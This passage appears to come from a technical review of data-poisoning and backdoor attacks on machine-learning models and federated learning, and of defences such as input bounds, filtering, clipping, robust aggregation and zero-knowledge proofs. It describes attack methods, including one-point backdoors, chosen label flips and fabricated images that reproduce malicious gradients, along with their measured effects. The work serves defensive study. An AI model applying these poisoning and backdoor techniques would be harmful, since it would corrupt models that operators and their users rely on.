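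None of these numbers is a worst case. Several of the attacks did less damage to Enron as the number of poisoned points grew, which would not happen with an optimal attack. Suya and colleagues also computed an approximate upper limit on the error at 3 per cent poison, by searching for the model that gives the tightest bound. The limit was 20.1 per cent for the digits 1 and 7, where the best attack reached 3.6 per cent, and 34.9 per cent for Dogfish, where the best attack reached 8.7 per cent. No attack tried on the digits has done much damage, but the limit does not rule out a much stronger one.

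### Widening and narrowing the permitted set

Because datasets differ in many ways, Suya and colleagues isolated the effect of the bound by varying it on a single dataset. They kept the honest images of 1s and 7s unchanged and let poisoned pixels exceed the normal maximum of 1. The error added by the attack grew steadily as the bound loosened, from 2.4 points at the normal maximum to 3.6 at a maximum of 2, 7.8 at 5 and 15.6 at 10.

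Two filters from a 2017 defence by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang were used to narrow the permitted set. A sphere filter discards points too far from the centre of their class. A slab filter does the same, but measures distance only along the line between the two class centres.

| Dataset and poison | Added error without filters | Added error with filters | Gap / size without filters | Gap / size with filters |
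|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7, 10% | 7.7 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Dogfish, 3% | 8.7 | 4.3 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Enron, 3% | 31.9 | 25.6 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The filters made Enron's permitted set about a tenth as wide, relative to the gap between the classes, but prevented only a fifth of the damage. They did not widen the gap itself, which remained small at 1.18 standard deviations. They also discarded some honest points, which doubled the error without any poison from 1.2 to 2.4 per cent for the digits 1 and 7.

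An operator can reduce the damage from permitted inputs by choosing better features. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, using features computed by neural networks. The poison did less damage when the features came from a deeper network or one with more training. This only helps if the attacker has not poisoned the network that supplies the features.

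The 2017 defence included a method for computing an upper limit on the damage from points that pass its filters, and the proof of the bound above builds on that method. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang later designed attacks whose points pass the filters and still do harm. Suya and colleagues quote a result in which such an attack raised the error of an IMDB film review classifier from 11.9 to 31.0 per cent. Poisoned points can also move the class centres if a filter estimates them from the data it receives, a problem that a fixed pixel range avoids.

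*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) reports that when poisoned points stayed close to honest ones, several filtering defences left regression models less accurate than having no defence.

### Exact worst cases for small models

For very small models, the gap between the best known attack and the proved limit can be closed. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Some of its variables are continuous, such as the features of a poisoned point, and others are yes-or-no choices, such as whether the attacker replaces a given honest point.

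A solver then searches for the most damaging permitted attack. As it runs, it records the worst attack found so far and an upper bound on the damage any permitted attack can do. If the damage from that attack equals the bound, the solver has proved that no permitted attack is worse. If it runs out of time first, the bound still holds but may overstate the possible damage.

The method works only if the input domain is bounded. It expresses the yes-or-no choices as inequalities, using constants at least as large as any value the quantities involved can take, and no such constants exist when inputs are unlimited. A very wide domain requires large constants, which make the ceiling on damage looser and the search slower. Sosnin and colleagues reduce this problem by calculating honest and poisoned points separately, so that only the poisoned ones need the large constants.

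All the models they tested were linear, and each run had an hour:

- On 80 measurements of iris flowers with four features, the attacker could replace eight points with any others in the domain.
- On 320 diabetes records with ten features, the attacker could change 50 labels by up to 0.5 each. The worst attack made the training loss oscillate, so the model never settled.
- On 100 artificial points in two interlocking half-moons, the attacker could only flip labels. The solver proved which attack was worst for up to five flips, but not for six or more.

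Earlier methods, which compute a region containing every model an attacker could produce, could not guarantee any accuracy above zero in these tests. The exact results are an advance, though on tiny problems. They apply only to one random starting point and one order of the training data, and only if each poisoned point replaces an honest one in that order. Computing them requires the honest data, which a federated server doesn't have.

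### One point in a direction that honest data don't use

A model can perform perfectly on honest data and still contain a backdoor, which makes it give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input carries a certain pattern. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that a single poisoned point can create one. Their attacker knows only general facts, such as the number of honest data points, their maximum length R and the training settings, and not the points themselves.

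The simplest case is a direction in which every honest point is zero, such as a corner pixel that is always black. Suppose training minimises

½|w|² + C × (sum of the hinge losses)

and the attacker adds a point of length r in the unused direction, with label 1. Let a be the model's weight in that direction. Only the penalty and the poisoned point affect it, so training minimises

½a² + C × max(0, 1 − ar)

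The solution is a = Cr as long as Cr² is below 1, and a = 1/r for longer points. Once r exceeds 1/√C, the poisoned point therefore gets the full score of 1, however many honest points there are. The experiments use C = 1, so a length just over 1 is enough.

The attacker later triggers the backdoor by adding a multiple of the poisoned point to an input. On inputs without this addition, the model makes the same predictions as if the attack had never happened. Peinemann and colleagues checked this by adding a feature that was zero in all honest data. Predictions from the clean and poisoned models agreed to two decimal places on 100 test points.

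A bound on inputs works better here if the penalty doesn't weaken as the dataset grows. Adding the penalty of 0.05|w|², suggested earlier for restoring strong convexity, to the average loss rather than the sum achieves this. It is equivalent to setting C = 10/N for N data points, so the input length needed for the full score grows as √(N/10) and is 10 for 1,000 points. If no input may be longer than 1, the attacker of a 1,000-point model gets a weight of only 0.01 and needs a patch of length 100 to raise a score from −1 to 0. The attack then fails if the finished model also rejects inputs longer than 1.

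When honest data use every direction, the attacker draws a random one. In high dimensions, this is nearly at right angles to most honest points. Let τ be an upper limit on the cosine of the angle between the poisoned point and any of n honest points. For the sum of losses, the proof requires

r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

With 1,000 honest points, R = 1, C = 1 and τ = 0.1, the poisoned point in the proof must be about 100 times as long as the longest honest one. Even a loose bound would exclude it. However, the proof allows for the case where all the honest points oppose the poisoned point as strongly as possible, and much shorter points worked in the experiments. The poisoned point was no longer than R for a linear classifier on the Spambase spam dataset, a linear regression on Parkinson's disease data and a neural network on CIFAR-10.

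A limit on length alone would therefore not have stopped these three attacks during training. On CIFAR-10, though, the patch was about four times as long as R, so a limit on inputs to the finished model could have blocked it. Limits on individual features may also help, since pixels and word counts can't be negative and about half the entries of a random direction are.

### Attackers who can change only labels

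*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that an attacker can do harm even under the strictest limit on features, which is to change none of them. The attacker receives honest images and can only change some of their labels. Every poisoned image is genuine, so no input domain that accepts the honest data can exclude it.

In each round, the attacker controls a fraction k of the data points and may change the labels of a fraction b of those, so it can change a fraction kb of all labels. For example, an attacker that controls 20 per cent of the data and may change half of those labels can change 10 per cent of all labels.

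The attacker tries to make the combined gradient point as far away from the honest one as possible. For softmax regression, let g_c be the part of the honest gradient that belongs to class c. Changing an image x from its true class y to class c counteracts the honest gradient in proportion to

g_c·x − g_y·x

For each image, the attacker finds the class that makes this value largest, then changes the labels of the images with the highest values. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this is the best choice for a single round when the server averages gradients. It may not be the best over all of training, since a different change now might do more harm later.

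Scaling every image to length 1 also limits the effect of flipping labels. Changing one label moves that image's gradient by exactly √2, so changing 5 per cent of all labels moves the average gradient by at most about 0.07. Early in training, the honest gradient can be much longer than that, so the model still improves. As the model improves, the honest gradient shrinks, and the attacker can start to reverse it.

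El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with budgets of 5 to 45 per cent of the labels, using 200 passes over the data and six runs of each experiment. Changing 5 per cent of the labels was enough to lower accuracy or make training unstable, and larger budgets did more damage. Chosen flips generally did more harm than the same number of random ones, so the effect isn't just label noise. The attack also lowered the accuracy of a small neural network, and still worked when the server used two kinds of robust aggregation instead of an average.

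For the same total number of label changes, an attacker often did more damage by controlling more data than by changing a larger fraction of its labels. An attacker with 40 per cent of the data who can change a quarter of its labels can pick the most harmful changes from a large pool of images. An attacker with 10 per cent of the data must change every label to make as many changes, including those that do little harm. A cap on label changes per client is therefore weak protection against an attacker with many clients.

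This attacker knows the current parameters and the honest gradient, and it chooses new labels every round. An ordinary malicious client would have to estimate the honest gradient from its own data, which El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi expect to weaken the attack.

Label changes can also create backdoors with little loss of accuracy. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, changed 2 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10. The resulting neural network gave the attacker's chosen label to 99.4 per cent of images containing the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 1.8 per cent.

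## Experiments on neural networks

The previous section's limits on damage rely on convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Finding out what permitted inputs can do to a network therefore mostly requires experiments.

Until recently, data poisoning appeared less harmful than gradient attacks in these experiments. Gradient attacks could reduce an image classifier to guessing, while fabricated data usually only lowered its accuracy. Liu, Backes and Zhang reported heavier damage from data poisoning in 2023, but they needed at least 80 per cent poisoned data. Bouaziz and colleagues argue that such comparisons put data poisoners at a disadvantage, because they had to fix all their data before training began, while gradient attackers could respond to the model at every training step. They gave both attackers the same opportunities and measured the remaining difference.

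### Two attackers on equal terms

Bouaziz and colleagues trained their models on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes over the data. The main model was a small convolutional network, which detects local patterns by applying the same filters across an image. The other was a small vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate. At every step, the attacker saw the current weights and added newly computed poison to the batch of honest images. The poison made up between 1 and 48 per cent of the batch. They ran each experiment four times, with different starting weights and a different split of the data each time.

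The attacker tried three kinds of malicious gradient:

- Gradient Ascent makes the combined gradient point directly away from the honest one, so that training increases the loss.
- Orthogonal Gradient puts the combined gradient at right angles to the honest one, so that training should stall.
- Little is Enough, which Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg proposed in 2019, starts from the honest average and shifts every entry by a multiple of that entry's standard deviation. The attacker picks the multiple that moves the server's result furthest.

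When the server used a plain average, an attacker who could send these vectors directly always kept the convolutional network's accuracy to about 10 per cent or less, no better than guessing, even when only 1 per cent of the gradients were malicious.

### Searching for images with a given gradient

A data poisoner needs images and labels whose gradient has the same effect as a malicious gradient. To find them, Bouaziz and colleagues adapted a method from privacy research. Someone who intercepts a client's gradient can try to reconstruct the private images behind it by adjusting an arbitrary image until its gradient matches. Bouaziz and colleagues used a malicious gradient as the target instead of an intercepted one.

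The eavesdropper knows that a solution exists, because real images produced the gradient. The permitted images may not be able to produce a malicious gradient exactly, so the attacker usually has to approximate it.

Bouaziz and colleagues use a small example to illustrate that approximating a crafted gradient can be enough to damage a model. Each data point has two features between 0 and 1, and its label is 1 if exactly one of them exceeds 0.5. They trained a network on 1,000 such points, then took one more training step after adding many copies of a single permitted point. When the copies made up 0.5 per cent of the data, no choice of point reduced the network to guessing, but at 10 per cent the most damaging choice nearly did.

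### Valid images at 1 per cent

The main result on CIFAR-10 is for plain gradient descent with a plain average. The attacker used the Little is Enough attack and submitted only images with valid pixel values. With 1 per cent of the data points poisoned, three of the four runs diverged, meaning that training broke down. The damage was severe even though Bouaziz and colleagues tested each model with the weights from its best pass over the data.

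When 1 per cent of the points were poisoned, the other two attacks slowed training only slightly. Gradient Ascent's aim is hard to achieve at that share. To reverse the average, each poisoned point must outweigh 99 honest ones, so its gradient must be more than 99 times as long as the honest average.

Little is Enough only has to subtract a positive amount from every entry of the gradient, not reverse it. The server then subtracts the gradient, so the attack pushes every parameter upwards. The pushes have the same direction at every step, so they can add up. Larger weights also let permitted images produce longer gradients, which would strengthen later pushes. This may be why training diverged, but Bouaziz and colleagues did not test the explanation, and the fabricated images only roughly reproduce the intended gradient.

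### Three permitted sets

To isolate the effect of the input domain, Bouaziz and colleagues repeated this attack with three permitted sets:

- any real numbers as pixel values
- valid images, with whole numbers from 0 to 255
- valid images that are also very close to an honest one

The tighter the set of allowed inputs, the less damage the attack did by the end of training, although three of four runs with the middle set diverged. Bouaziz and colleagues give the accuracies only in a chart. In Lu and colleagues' tests, clipping the poisoned images also weakened the attack.

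The definition of the third set is puzzling. It limits the sum of all changes to an image to 32/255, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Under this definition, the attacker could change 32 of the 3,072 pixel values by 1/255 each, which nobody would see. A limit of 32/255 on each value separately would be more usual in research on manipulated images, and may be the intended definition.

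The third set also differs from the second because an operator can announce a range for pixel values but can't tell clients to stay close to honest images that nobody has seen. Even if the operator could, that rule wouldn't stop label flips, which were nearly as effective as the Little is Enough attack when El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested them against robust aggregation.

### Adam

Plain gradient descent takes a step proportional to the gradient, so one huge gradient can move the model's parameters far from good values. Adam, a widely used alternative, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. When the server used Adam, data poisoning slowed the convolutional network's training but did not make it collapse. The table gives the best validation accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the pass in which the model reached it.

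| Poisoned share of data points | Gradient Ascent | Orthogonal Gradient | Little is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 (4) | 67.1 (4) | 67.1 (4) |
| 1% | 66.4 (5) | 66.4 (5) | 66.3 (6) |
| 5% | 66.5 (7) | 65.3 (7) | 66.3 (7) |
| 10% | 63.6 (19) | 63.9 (14) | 65.7 (10) |
| 20% | 61.2 (34) | 62.5 (17) | 62.1 (22) |

At 20 per cent, Gradient Ascent lowered the model's accuracy by only six percentage points, but the model took more than eight times as long to reach its best accuracy. The slowdown alone makes this a serious attack for an operator who pays for computing time.

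Adam did not protect the network against attackers who sent invented gradients. With a 1 per cent share, they held the network at about 10 per cent accuracy, as they did under plain gradient descent. Combining Adam with the requirement to compute gradients from valid images did protect it. Bouaziz and colleagues compared the three permitted sets only under plain gradient descent, so it is unclear how much of this protection came from the limits on pixel values.

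### Multi-Krum and early stopping

Bouaziz and colleagues also tested Multi-Krum, set to tolerate 10 per cent malicious updates. With this setting, it keeps slightly less than 90 per cent of the updates and averages them. The next table shows how often it kept the gradients of fabricated images.

| Attack | 1% poisoned | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Ascent | 0% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 91% |
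| Orthogonal Gradient | 0% | 0.03% | 18% | 85% |
| Little is Enough | 92% | 91% | 97% | 87% |

Multi-Krum rejected almost all the poison from the first two attacks until the share of poison reached the tolerance. It accepted poison from Little is Enough about as often as it accepted the average update. This attack was designed to stay within the spread of honest gradients, and the fabricated images preserved that property. With 5 per cent poisoned data, the attack sharply reduced the model's accuracy.

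But attacks that passed the filter did not always do damage. Little is Enough passed just as often at a 1 per cent share, and Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that Multi-Krum made the model more robust overall, though slightly less accurate. Even invented gradients did less damage at that share, leaving the network with 41.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 15.0 per cent at a 5 per cent share and about 10 per cent under a plain average.

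Early stopping keeps the version of the model that did best on validation data instead of the last one. It limited the damage in the comparison of permitted sets, because a model may learn something useful before the attack takes effect. It helps less when training breaks down early, and a federated server would need its own clean validation data to use it.

### The vision transformer

Attacks on the vision transformer needed a higher poisoned share to succeed. Bouaziz and colleagues trained it with Adam, as is usual for such networks. The ranking of the attacks was reversed. Gradient Ascent and Orthogonal Gradient could reduce the model to random guessing at a high enough share, but Little is Enough only slowed training. Adam therefore doesn't always prevent a collapse, and a defence that works for one architecture may fail for another.

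### How well the results carry over to federated learning

The version that Bouaziz and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2025 has the same CIFAR-10 results but a more cautious discussion. They now describe their assumptions as currently impractical, partly because the attacker must see the weights and be able to add new data at every step.

These two assumptions are more plausible in federated learning, because clients see the current model and the server can't tell whether a client's data have changed since the last round. Regular participation is harder for a single client, but an attacker who controls 1 per cent of all clients would have about five of the 500 in a typical round of Mouri and colleagues' simulated system.

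The experiments did not include clients with their own datasets. Each poisoned point contributed a separate gradient to a shared batch, so the share of poisoned points would equal the share of poisoned clients only if every client computed its update from one point. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test the other updates that clients can produce when they average many points or take several local steps.

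A share of 1 per cent also understates the attacker's work. The attacker fabricates new images at every step, and over 50 passes these amount to about half the number in the honest training set. Each fabricated image requires a numerical search. Bouaziz and colleagues say that the computation needed for this search kept them from testing larger models and datasets.

Three of the four runs diverged, which shows that such a collapse can happen, but four runs are too few to estimate how often. By a standard calculation, this result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 19 and 99 per cent. The convolutional network was also weak by current standards, reaching only 67 per cent accuracy without an attack.

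The attacker's separate sample of images came from the same source as the honest data. Bouaziz and colleagues found that increasing the size of this sample beyond a certain point made little difference. They did not test a sample from a different source, although in federated learning each client's data usually come from its own user or hospital.

### Poison chosen before training

Two later studies relax some of these assumptions, but neither compares permitted sets. One varies the number of malicious clients, and the other has no clients. This work leaves open whether a tighter bound increases the number of malicious clients needed to ruin a network, as it does for many targets in linear models.

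In *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026), the study without clients, the attacker chooses all the poison in advance. The attack targets rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type of neuron that passes positive inputs on and outputs zero for negative ones. If a neuron's input is negative for every image, its output is always zero and its incoming weights receive no gradient, so it may never recover.

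The attacker prepares a copy of the network in a state meant to make many neurons inactive. It then searches for images whose gradients point in the same direction as the gradients in that state, and adds them to the training data. The learner shuffles all the data and trains a new network from independent starting weights, so the poison has to work without the prepared copy.

Li and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 200 fabricated images, all with the same label, alongside 60,000 honest ones. They tried each of the ten digits as the label and prepared the copy in two ways. After five passes, most of the poisoned networks had an accuracy of about 86 to 88 per cent, compared with 96 per cent without poison. In one version of the attack, images labelled 9 had almost no effect on accuracy. In the other, the networks poisoned with images labelled 6 or 9 lost accuracy at first but largely recovered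 by the fifth pass.

More poison did not always do more harm. When Li and colleagues added 200 images per digit, 2,000 in total, both versions of the attack did early damage that had almost disappeared by the end.

A loss of eight to ten percentage points is roughly the share of one digit in the test set, so the poisoned networks may have stopped recognising a single digit while still classifying the others normally. This would fit the sudden recoveries, but the study reports only overall accuracy, not accuracy for each digit. Each result comes from one run, and some of the networks that did not recover might have done so with more training.

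The network used Adadelta, an update rule that, like Adam, adjusts its steps to the size of recent gradients. This did not prevent moderate damage here, even though the attacker could not revise the poison. However, the attacker, unlike a federated client, knew the whole training set.

Li and colleagues also tried an attack that only changes the order of honest images. Placing 100 chosen images at the start of training lowered the final accuracy from 95.9 to 95.0 per cent. No bound on inputs can prevent this attack, but its effect is small and may be partly chance, since reordering 20 images did more lasting harm than reordering 50.

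### Poison from several clients

Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025) vary the number of malicious clients in *FedPoisonTTP*, which concerns a different stage of learning. Their clients start with a trained model and keep adjusting it to new, unlabelled images, for instance by making its predictions more confident. The clients send their adjusted models to the server, which combines them. A malicious client alters some of its images within a fixed limit and keeps its update small enough to avoid suspicion.

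In the main test, ten clients classified heavily distorted CIFAR images. Five of the clients were malicious and altered half of their images. With Federated Averaging and Tent, a common adjustment method, the honest clients' accuracy fell from 81.2 to 78.0 per cent with ten classes, and from 68.1 to 55.2 per cent with 100 classes.

In this system, the attacker could increase the damage despite the limit on each image, either by adding malicious clients or by altering a larger share of the images. As the number of malicious clients rose from zero to the highest tested, average accuracy fell by 8 points with ten classes and by 17 with 100. Increasing the share of altered images with five malicious clients did more damage, lowering accuracy by up to 17 points with ten classes and 30 with 100.

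The attacker estimated the other clients' contribution from recent changes in the global model, so it did not need to see what they sent. Farhadkhani and colleagues' counter-gradient attack makes a similar estimate. Attackers with full knowledge of the model usually did only slightly more damage, and sometimes slightly less.

Iftee and colleagues kept the limit on alterations fixed in these comparisons, but they also tested a softer restriction, which penalises altered images that produce unusual activity inside the network. With their most damaging method, this penalty slightly weakened the attack on ten classes, raising honest clients' accuracy from 77.5 to 78.0 per cent. On 100 classes it strengthened the attack, lowering accuracy from 58.3 to 55.2 per cent. Altered images that resemble honest clients' images inside the network may influence other clients' models more effectively, so requiring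 inputs to look typical may not reduce the damage.

Other evidence suggests that poisoning is much less effective when a server combines updates from many clients. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites measurements in which data with false labels did little harm in federated learning because aggregation diluted its effect.

Attackers can try to compensate with better data. In *PCDM*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider malicious clients that control their datasets but not the training process. These clients generate images with a diffusion model, which works by gradually removing noise, and use an adjustable setting to control how harmful the images are. In tests on five datasets and against eleven defences, Sun and colleagues report that the attack did more damage and produced fewer statistical anomalies than earlier attacks. Because the method aims for images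 that look legitimate, a rule about pixel values alone would do little to exclude them.

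## Whether the server can enforce the bound, and how it compares with limits on updates

The limits in the preceding sections hold only for attackers who obey the rule on inputs, which a real attacker doesn't have to do. Client C can agree to keep its features between 0 and 1 and still send (52, 11), because the server receives only the vector, not the inputs. The bound would then restrict only the honest clients, and C would keep the full control it had before.

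An operator can try to make sure that each update came from permitted data, or can limit the updates themselves. Limits on updates are much easier to enforce, but they stop different attacks.

### Taking the computation out of the attacker's hands

If clients sent their data, the server could check the range and compute the gradients itself. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that recommendation systems typically work this way, with the platform recording what people view, like and share, and training on it centrally. This fully enforces any input bound, but it defeats the purpose of federated learning, since a hospital that may not export patient records, for example, couldn't take part.

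Trusted hardware could enforce the bound while the data stays on the client's device. Some processors have a sealed area that runs a program the device's owner can't alter and can sign a statement of which program ran. The operator could supply a program that rejects out-of-range inputs, computes the gradient and signs it, and the server would accept only signed updates. Every client would need suitable hardware, and the operator would have to trust its manufacturer. Researchers have extracted secret keys from such processors, and an attacker with a stolen key could sign any vector. Even when the hardware works, an attacker could give it an in-range picture found by numerical search instead of one taken by the camera.

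### What a zero-knowledge proof can show

A zero-knowledge proof lets a client convince the server that it knows data with a certain property, without revealing the data. *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers models built from decision trees, defines what such a proof must guarantee for training. A client that produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the agreed training algorithm produces the model. The server learns nothing about the dataset or the model except their commitments, short codes that tie the client to both without revealing either.

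*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes the same idea for training by gradients. The client's secret input is its features and labels, and the proof covers every step from that input to the updated parameters. An operator could add the condition that every feature and label lies in the permitted range. Boudou and colleagues recommend proofs of this kind, which can show that inputs lie in a suitable range and that updates are consistent with a dataset the client committed to at the start. A client tied to one dataset can't fabricate new images at every step, as the attacker did in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments. The client can still poison the data before committing to them, so Boudou and colleagues add that the server also needs a robust learning algorithm.

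These proofs require a lot of computation. Checking an update's length takes about one multiplication per entry. Computing a gradient in a fully connected network takes about three per parameter for every image, so a client with 6,000 images would have to prove about 18,000 times as many multiplications. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) lists correct execution of a training step among the things a client can prove, but notes that practical systems favour simple statements to limit the clients' work.

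Some systems use the name "proof of training" for something weaker. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025), a client commits to its trained model before it receives a test set, so it can't adjust the model to the test. It then proves how accurate the model is on that set. But the proof doesn't cover the training data, so a model with a backdoor would pass if it was accurate on ordinary test images.

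### Proofs that an update is small

The best-known systems instead prove something about the update, for cases where the server can't see it. Many federated systems hide individual updates because they can reveal the data behind them. In secure aggregation, clients add random numbers that cancel in the total. If client A adds 17 to its value and client B subtracts 17, the server still gets the right sum but can't read either value, so it can't tell if one is enormous.

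*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) added a check to secure aggregation. Each client commits to its update and proves that every entry lies within a range, or that the norm of the whole vector is within a limit.

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows any public check of the update that the server can write as additions and multiplications. Each client splits its update into shares for the other clients, so that a few shares reveal nothing about the update but enough of them determine it. To share the number 5, for instance, a client can pick a random line that has height 5 at zero, such as 5 + 3x, and hand out its heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Recovering the 5 then takes any two of those heights. The other clients use their shares to check a proof that the update passes, and the system leaves out any update that fails. With 100 clients and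 10 per cent poisoning, a round of training on MNIST took 2.4 seconds, and the model became as accurate as one trained without an attack.

A system that detects bad updates but can't leave them out has to abandon the round, so a single attacker could block training indefinitely. RoFL has this limitation. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) offers one version that only detects bad updates and another that leaves them out. For updates with 250,000 entries, a client needs up to 80 seconds of computation. If computation time grows in proportion to the number of entries, Bouaziz and colleagues' network of 1.6 million parameters would take up to eight and a half minutes per round.

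The version of ACORN that removes bad updates needs 9 to 13 message exchanges for 1,000 clients. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to three, with about 1.6 times the computation per client. It guarantees that malicious clients can affect the total only by submitting false updates that stay within a limit on their length or largest entry. The guarantee does not cover the data used to compute those updates.

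*ByzSFL* (2025) describes a more elaborate check. Each client calculates how much weight its own update should get under FLTrust, a rule that compares updates with one computed from the server's trusted data. The client then proves that its calculation is correct. The check considers an update's direction as well as its length, but again not the data behind it.

### Why a small update may not come from permitted data

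In the first round of the running example, with features from 0 to 1 and labels from 0 to 5, the longest permitted gradient is (−3, −3), which has length 4.24. To accept every honest update, the server must set its limit to at least that length. Client C can then invent the vector (4.15, 0.88) and prove that it is within the limit, although no permitted data can produce an entry above 2.

The difference grows over many rounds. The longest permitted gradient at the honest optimum has length 7.07, but the data point that produces it moves the final model by only 2.4, because the point's error shrinks as the model moves toward fitting it. If the server instead accepts any update up to length 7.07, C can send the same invented vector in every round and hold the model anywhere within 7.07 of the optimum. That includes (−4, 1), which is close to C's target of (−4, 0).

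In logistic regression without an intercept, clipping updates at R (shortening any longer update to length R) limits their length as much as requiring features of length at most R. In softmax regression, the matching threshold is √2·R. In least squares, no fixed threshold matches, because the longest permitted gradient changes with the model. The thresholds also stop matching when clients take several local steps, because five steps can produce a total update of length up to 5R from inputs within the bound.

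Even where the size limits match, clipping doesn't restrict an update's direction. Suppose the target is a logistic model with a parameter vector w of length 10, and 1,000 honest clients pull it back towards zero with an average gradient of length 0.01. The attackers must push outwards along w. Data can do this only weakly, since a point the model already classifies correctly has a small error.

| | Permitted data, features no longer than 1 | Invented updates, clipped at 1 |
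|---|---|---|
| Longest possible update | 1 | 1 |
| Strongest outward push along w | 0.028 | 1 |
| Minimum number of attackers | 360 | 10 |

Clipping also allows updates in directions that the domain excludes. For example, if all pictures must have black corners, a clipped update can still change a linear model's corner parameters a little every round, and no honest client's update will reverse the change.

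For a linear model, the server could close much of this gap without seeing any data. The set of averages that permitted data can produce depends only on the current parameters and the permitted features and labels. The server knows all of these, so it could reject any single-step update outside that set. A simple version would check each entry separately. In the first round of the example, permitted data give entries between −4 and 2, so C's best vector under this check is (2, 2), the same as if it had used permitted data. This check fits EIFFeL because it needs only public constants. But it wouldn't tie a client to one dataset, and it has no obvious counterpart for neural networks, whose possible gradients are hard to describe.

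### Clipping at a fixed or adaptive threshold

Clipping stops the crudest attacks on neural networks. Lycklama and colleagues tested backdoors that make a model read 7s as 1s or classify green cars as birds. One client, selected for one round, could implant a backdoor by scaling up its update 30-fold for the digits or 100-fold for the cars. Limiting the update's length to 4 for the digits and 5 for the cars prevented this. An attacker who took part in every round did better, but limits of 1 for the digits and 5 for the cars stopped these backdoors too, with hardly any loss of accuracy on other images.

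Clipping was much less effective against backdoors that target rare images, such as 7s written in the European style or aeroplanes in one airline's colours. Few honest clients hold such images, so their updates do little to counteract the backdoor. An input bound wouldn't help, because the attacker can use genuine images with false labels.

If the server weights updates by the number of data points each client declares, it has to clip them after the weighting. Otherwise, a client could undo the clipping by declaring more points.

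A fixed clipping threshold can also stop an aggregation rule from being robust. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Robustness by Clipping Gradients in Distributed Learning*, call a rule robust if its error is at most proportional to the spread of the honest updates. If all honest clients send the number 10, the spread is zero, so a robust rule has to return exactly 10. But if the server first clips every update at 1, the honest updates all become 1 and the rule can no longer recover the 10.

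Allouah and colleagues therefore set the threshold from the lengths of the updates. With f malicious clients among n, the server takes the k longest updates, where k is 2(f/n)(n − f) rounded down, and shortens them to the length of the next longest, which serves as the threshold. For 20 malicious clients among 100, it shortens the 32 longest updates to the length of the 33rd. At least 13 of the 33 longest come from honest clients, so no malicious update can end up longer than all the honest ones. If all the honest clients send updates of length 10, the threshold is at least 10 and their updates stay intact.

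This adaptive clipping preserves the guarantee of the aggregation rule applied after it. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also achieves a lower error than is otherwise possible when the share of malicious clients is close to the most that any algorithm can tolerate. The improvement requires a limit on the honest gradients at the start of training. In logistic regression, bounding honest clients' inputs ensures this limit, so an input bound can be useful even if attackers ignore it.

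### A penalty that caps each client's pull

Farhadkhani and colleagues use the training objective to limit the length of the gradient. The squared penalty in their personalised system has a gradient that grows with the distance between the local and global models. If the penalty is instead λ times the unsquared distance, the gradient has length λ however far apart the models are. An honest client therefore never sends a vector longer than λ, and the server can ignore any that is.

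In an earlier example, ten honest clients had local models at 2, and an attacker with a local model at −31 pulled the global model to −1. With the unsquared penalty, the global model stays at 2. If it dropped below 2, the honest clients would pull it up with a total strength of 10λ, while the attacker would pull it down with a strength of only λ. The result would be the same if the attacker's local model were at minus one million.

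On MNIST, the counter-gradient attack took over the global model under the squared penalty but failed under the unsquared one. For a slightly smoothed version of the unsquared penalty, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that if the attack settles anywhere short of its target, the attacker ends up sending a vector that points straight at the target, as an honest client that wanted the target model would.

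Unlike an input bound in regression, this cap holds without any limit on labels, and the server can check it by measuring each vector. Farhadkhani and colleagues' equivalence theorem also covers the unsquared penalty, so if clients may submit any amount of data, forcing them to compute their updates from data wouldn't further limit which final models an attacker can produce.

### Attackers confined to valid private reports

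A limit that the server can check perfectly may still be far too loose. In *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) attacked systems in which clients randomise their reports to protect their data. Under local differential privacy, changing one of a client's data points can change the probability of any report by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy.

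In one protocol, LDP-FL, the server announces a range from c − r to c + r for the parameters in each layer. The client replaces every parameter with one of two values,

c ± r(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)

and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. The server can discard any report that contains another value.

The randomisation puts these two values outside the range of honest parameters. At ε = 0.75, the setting for MNIST, each is 2.8r from c. An honest client whose parameter equals c sends each value half the time, whereas a malicious client can always send the higher one. Two malicious clients among 20 can therefore shift the average of every parameter at once by 0.28r, in whichever direction they choose.

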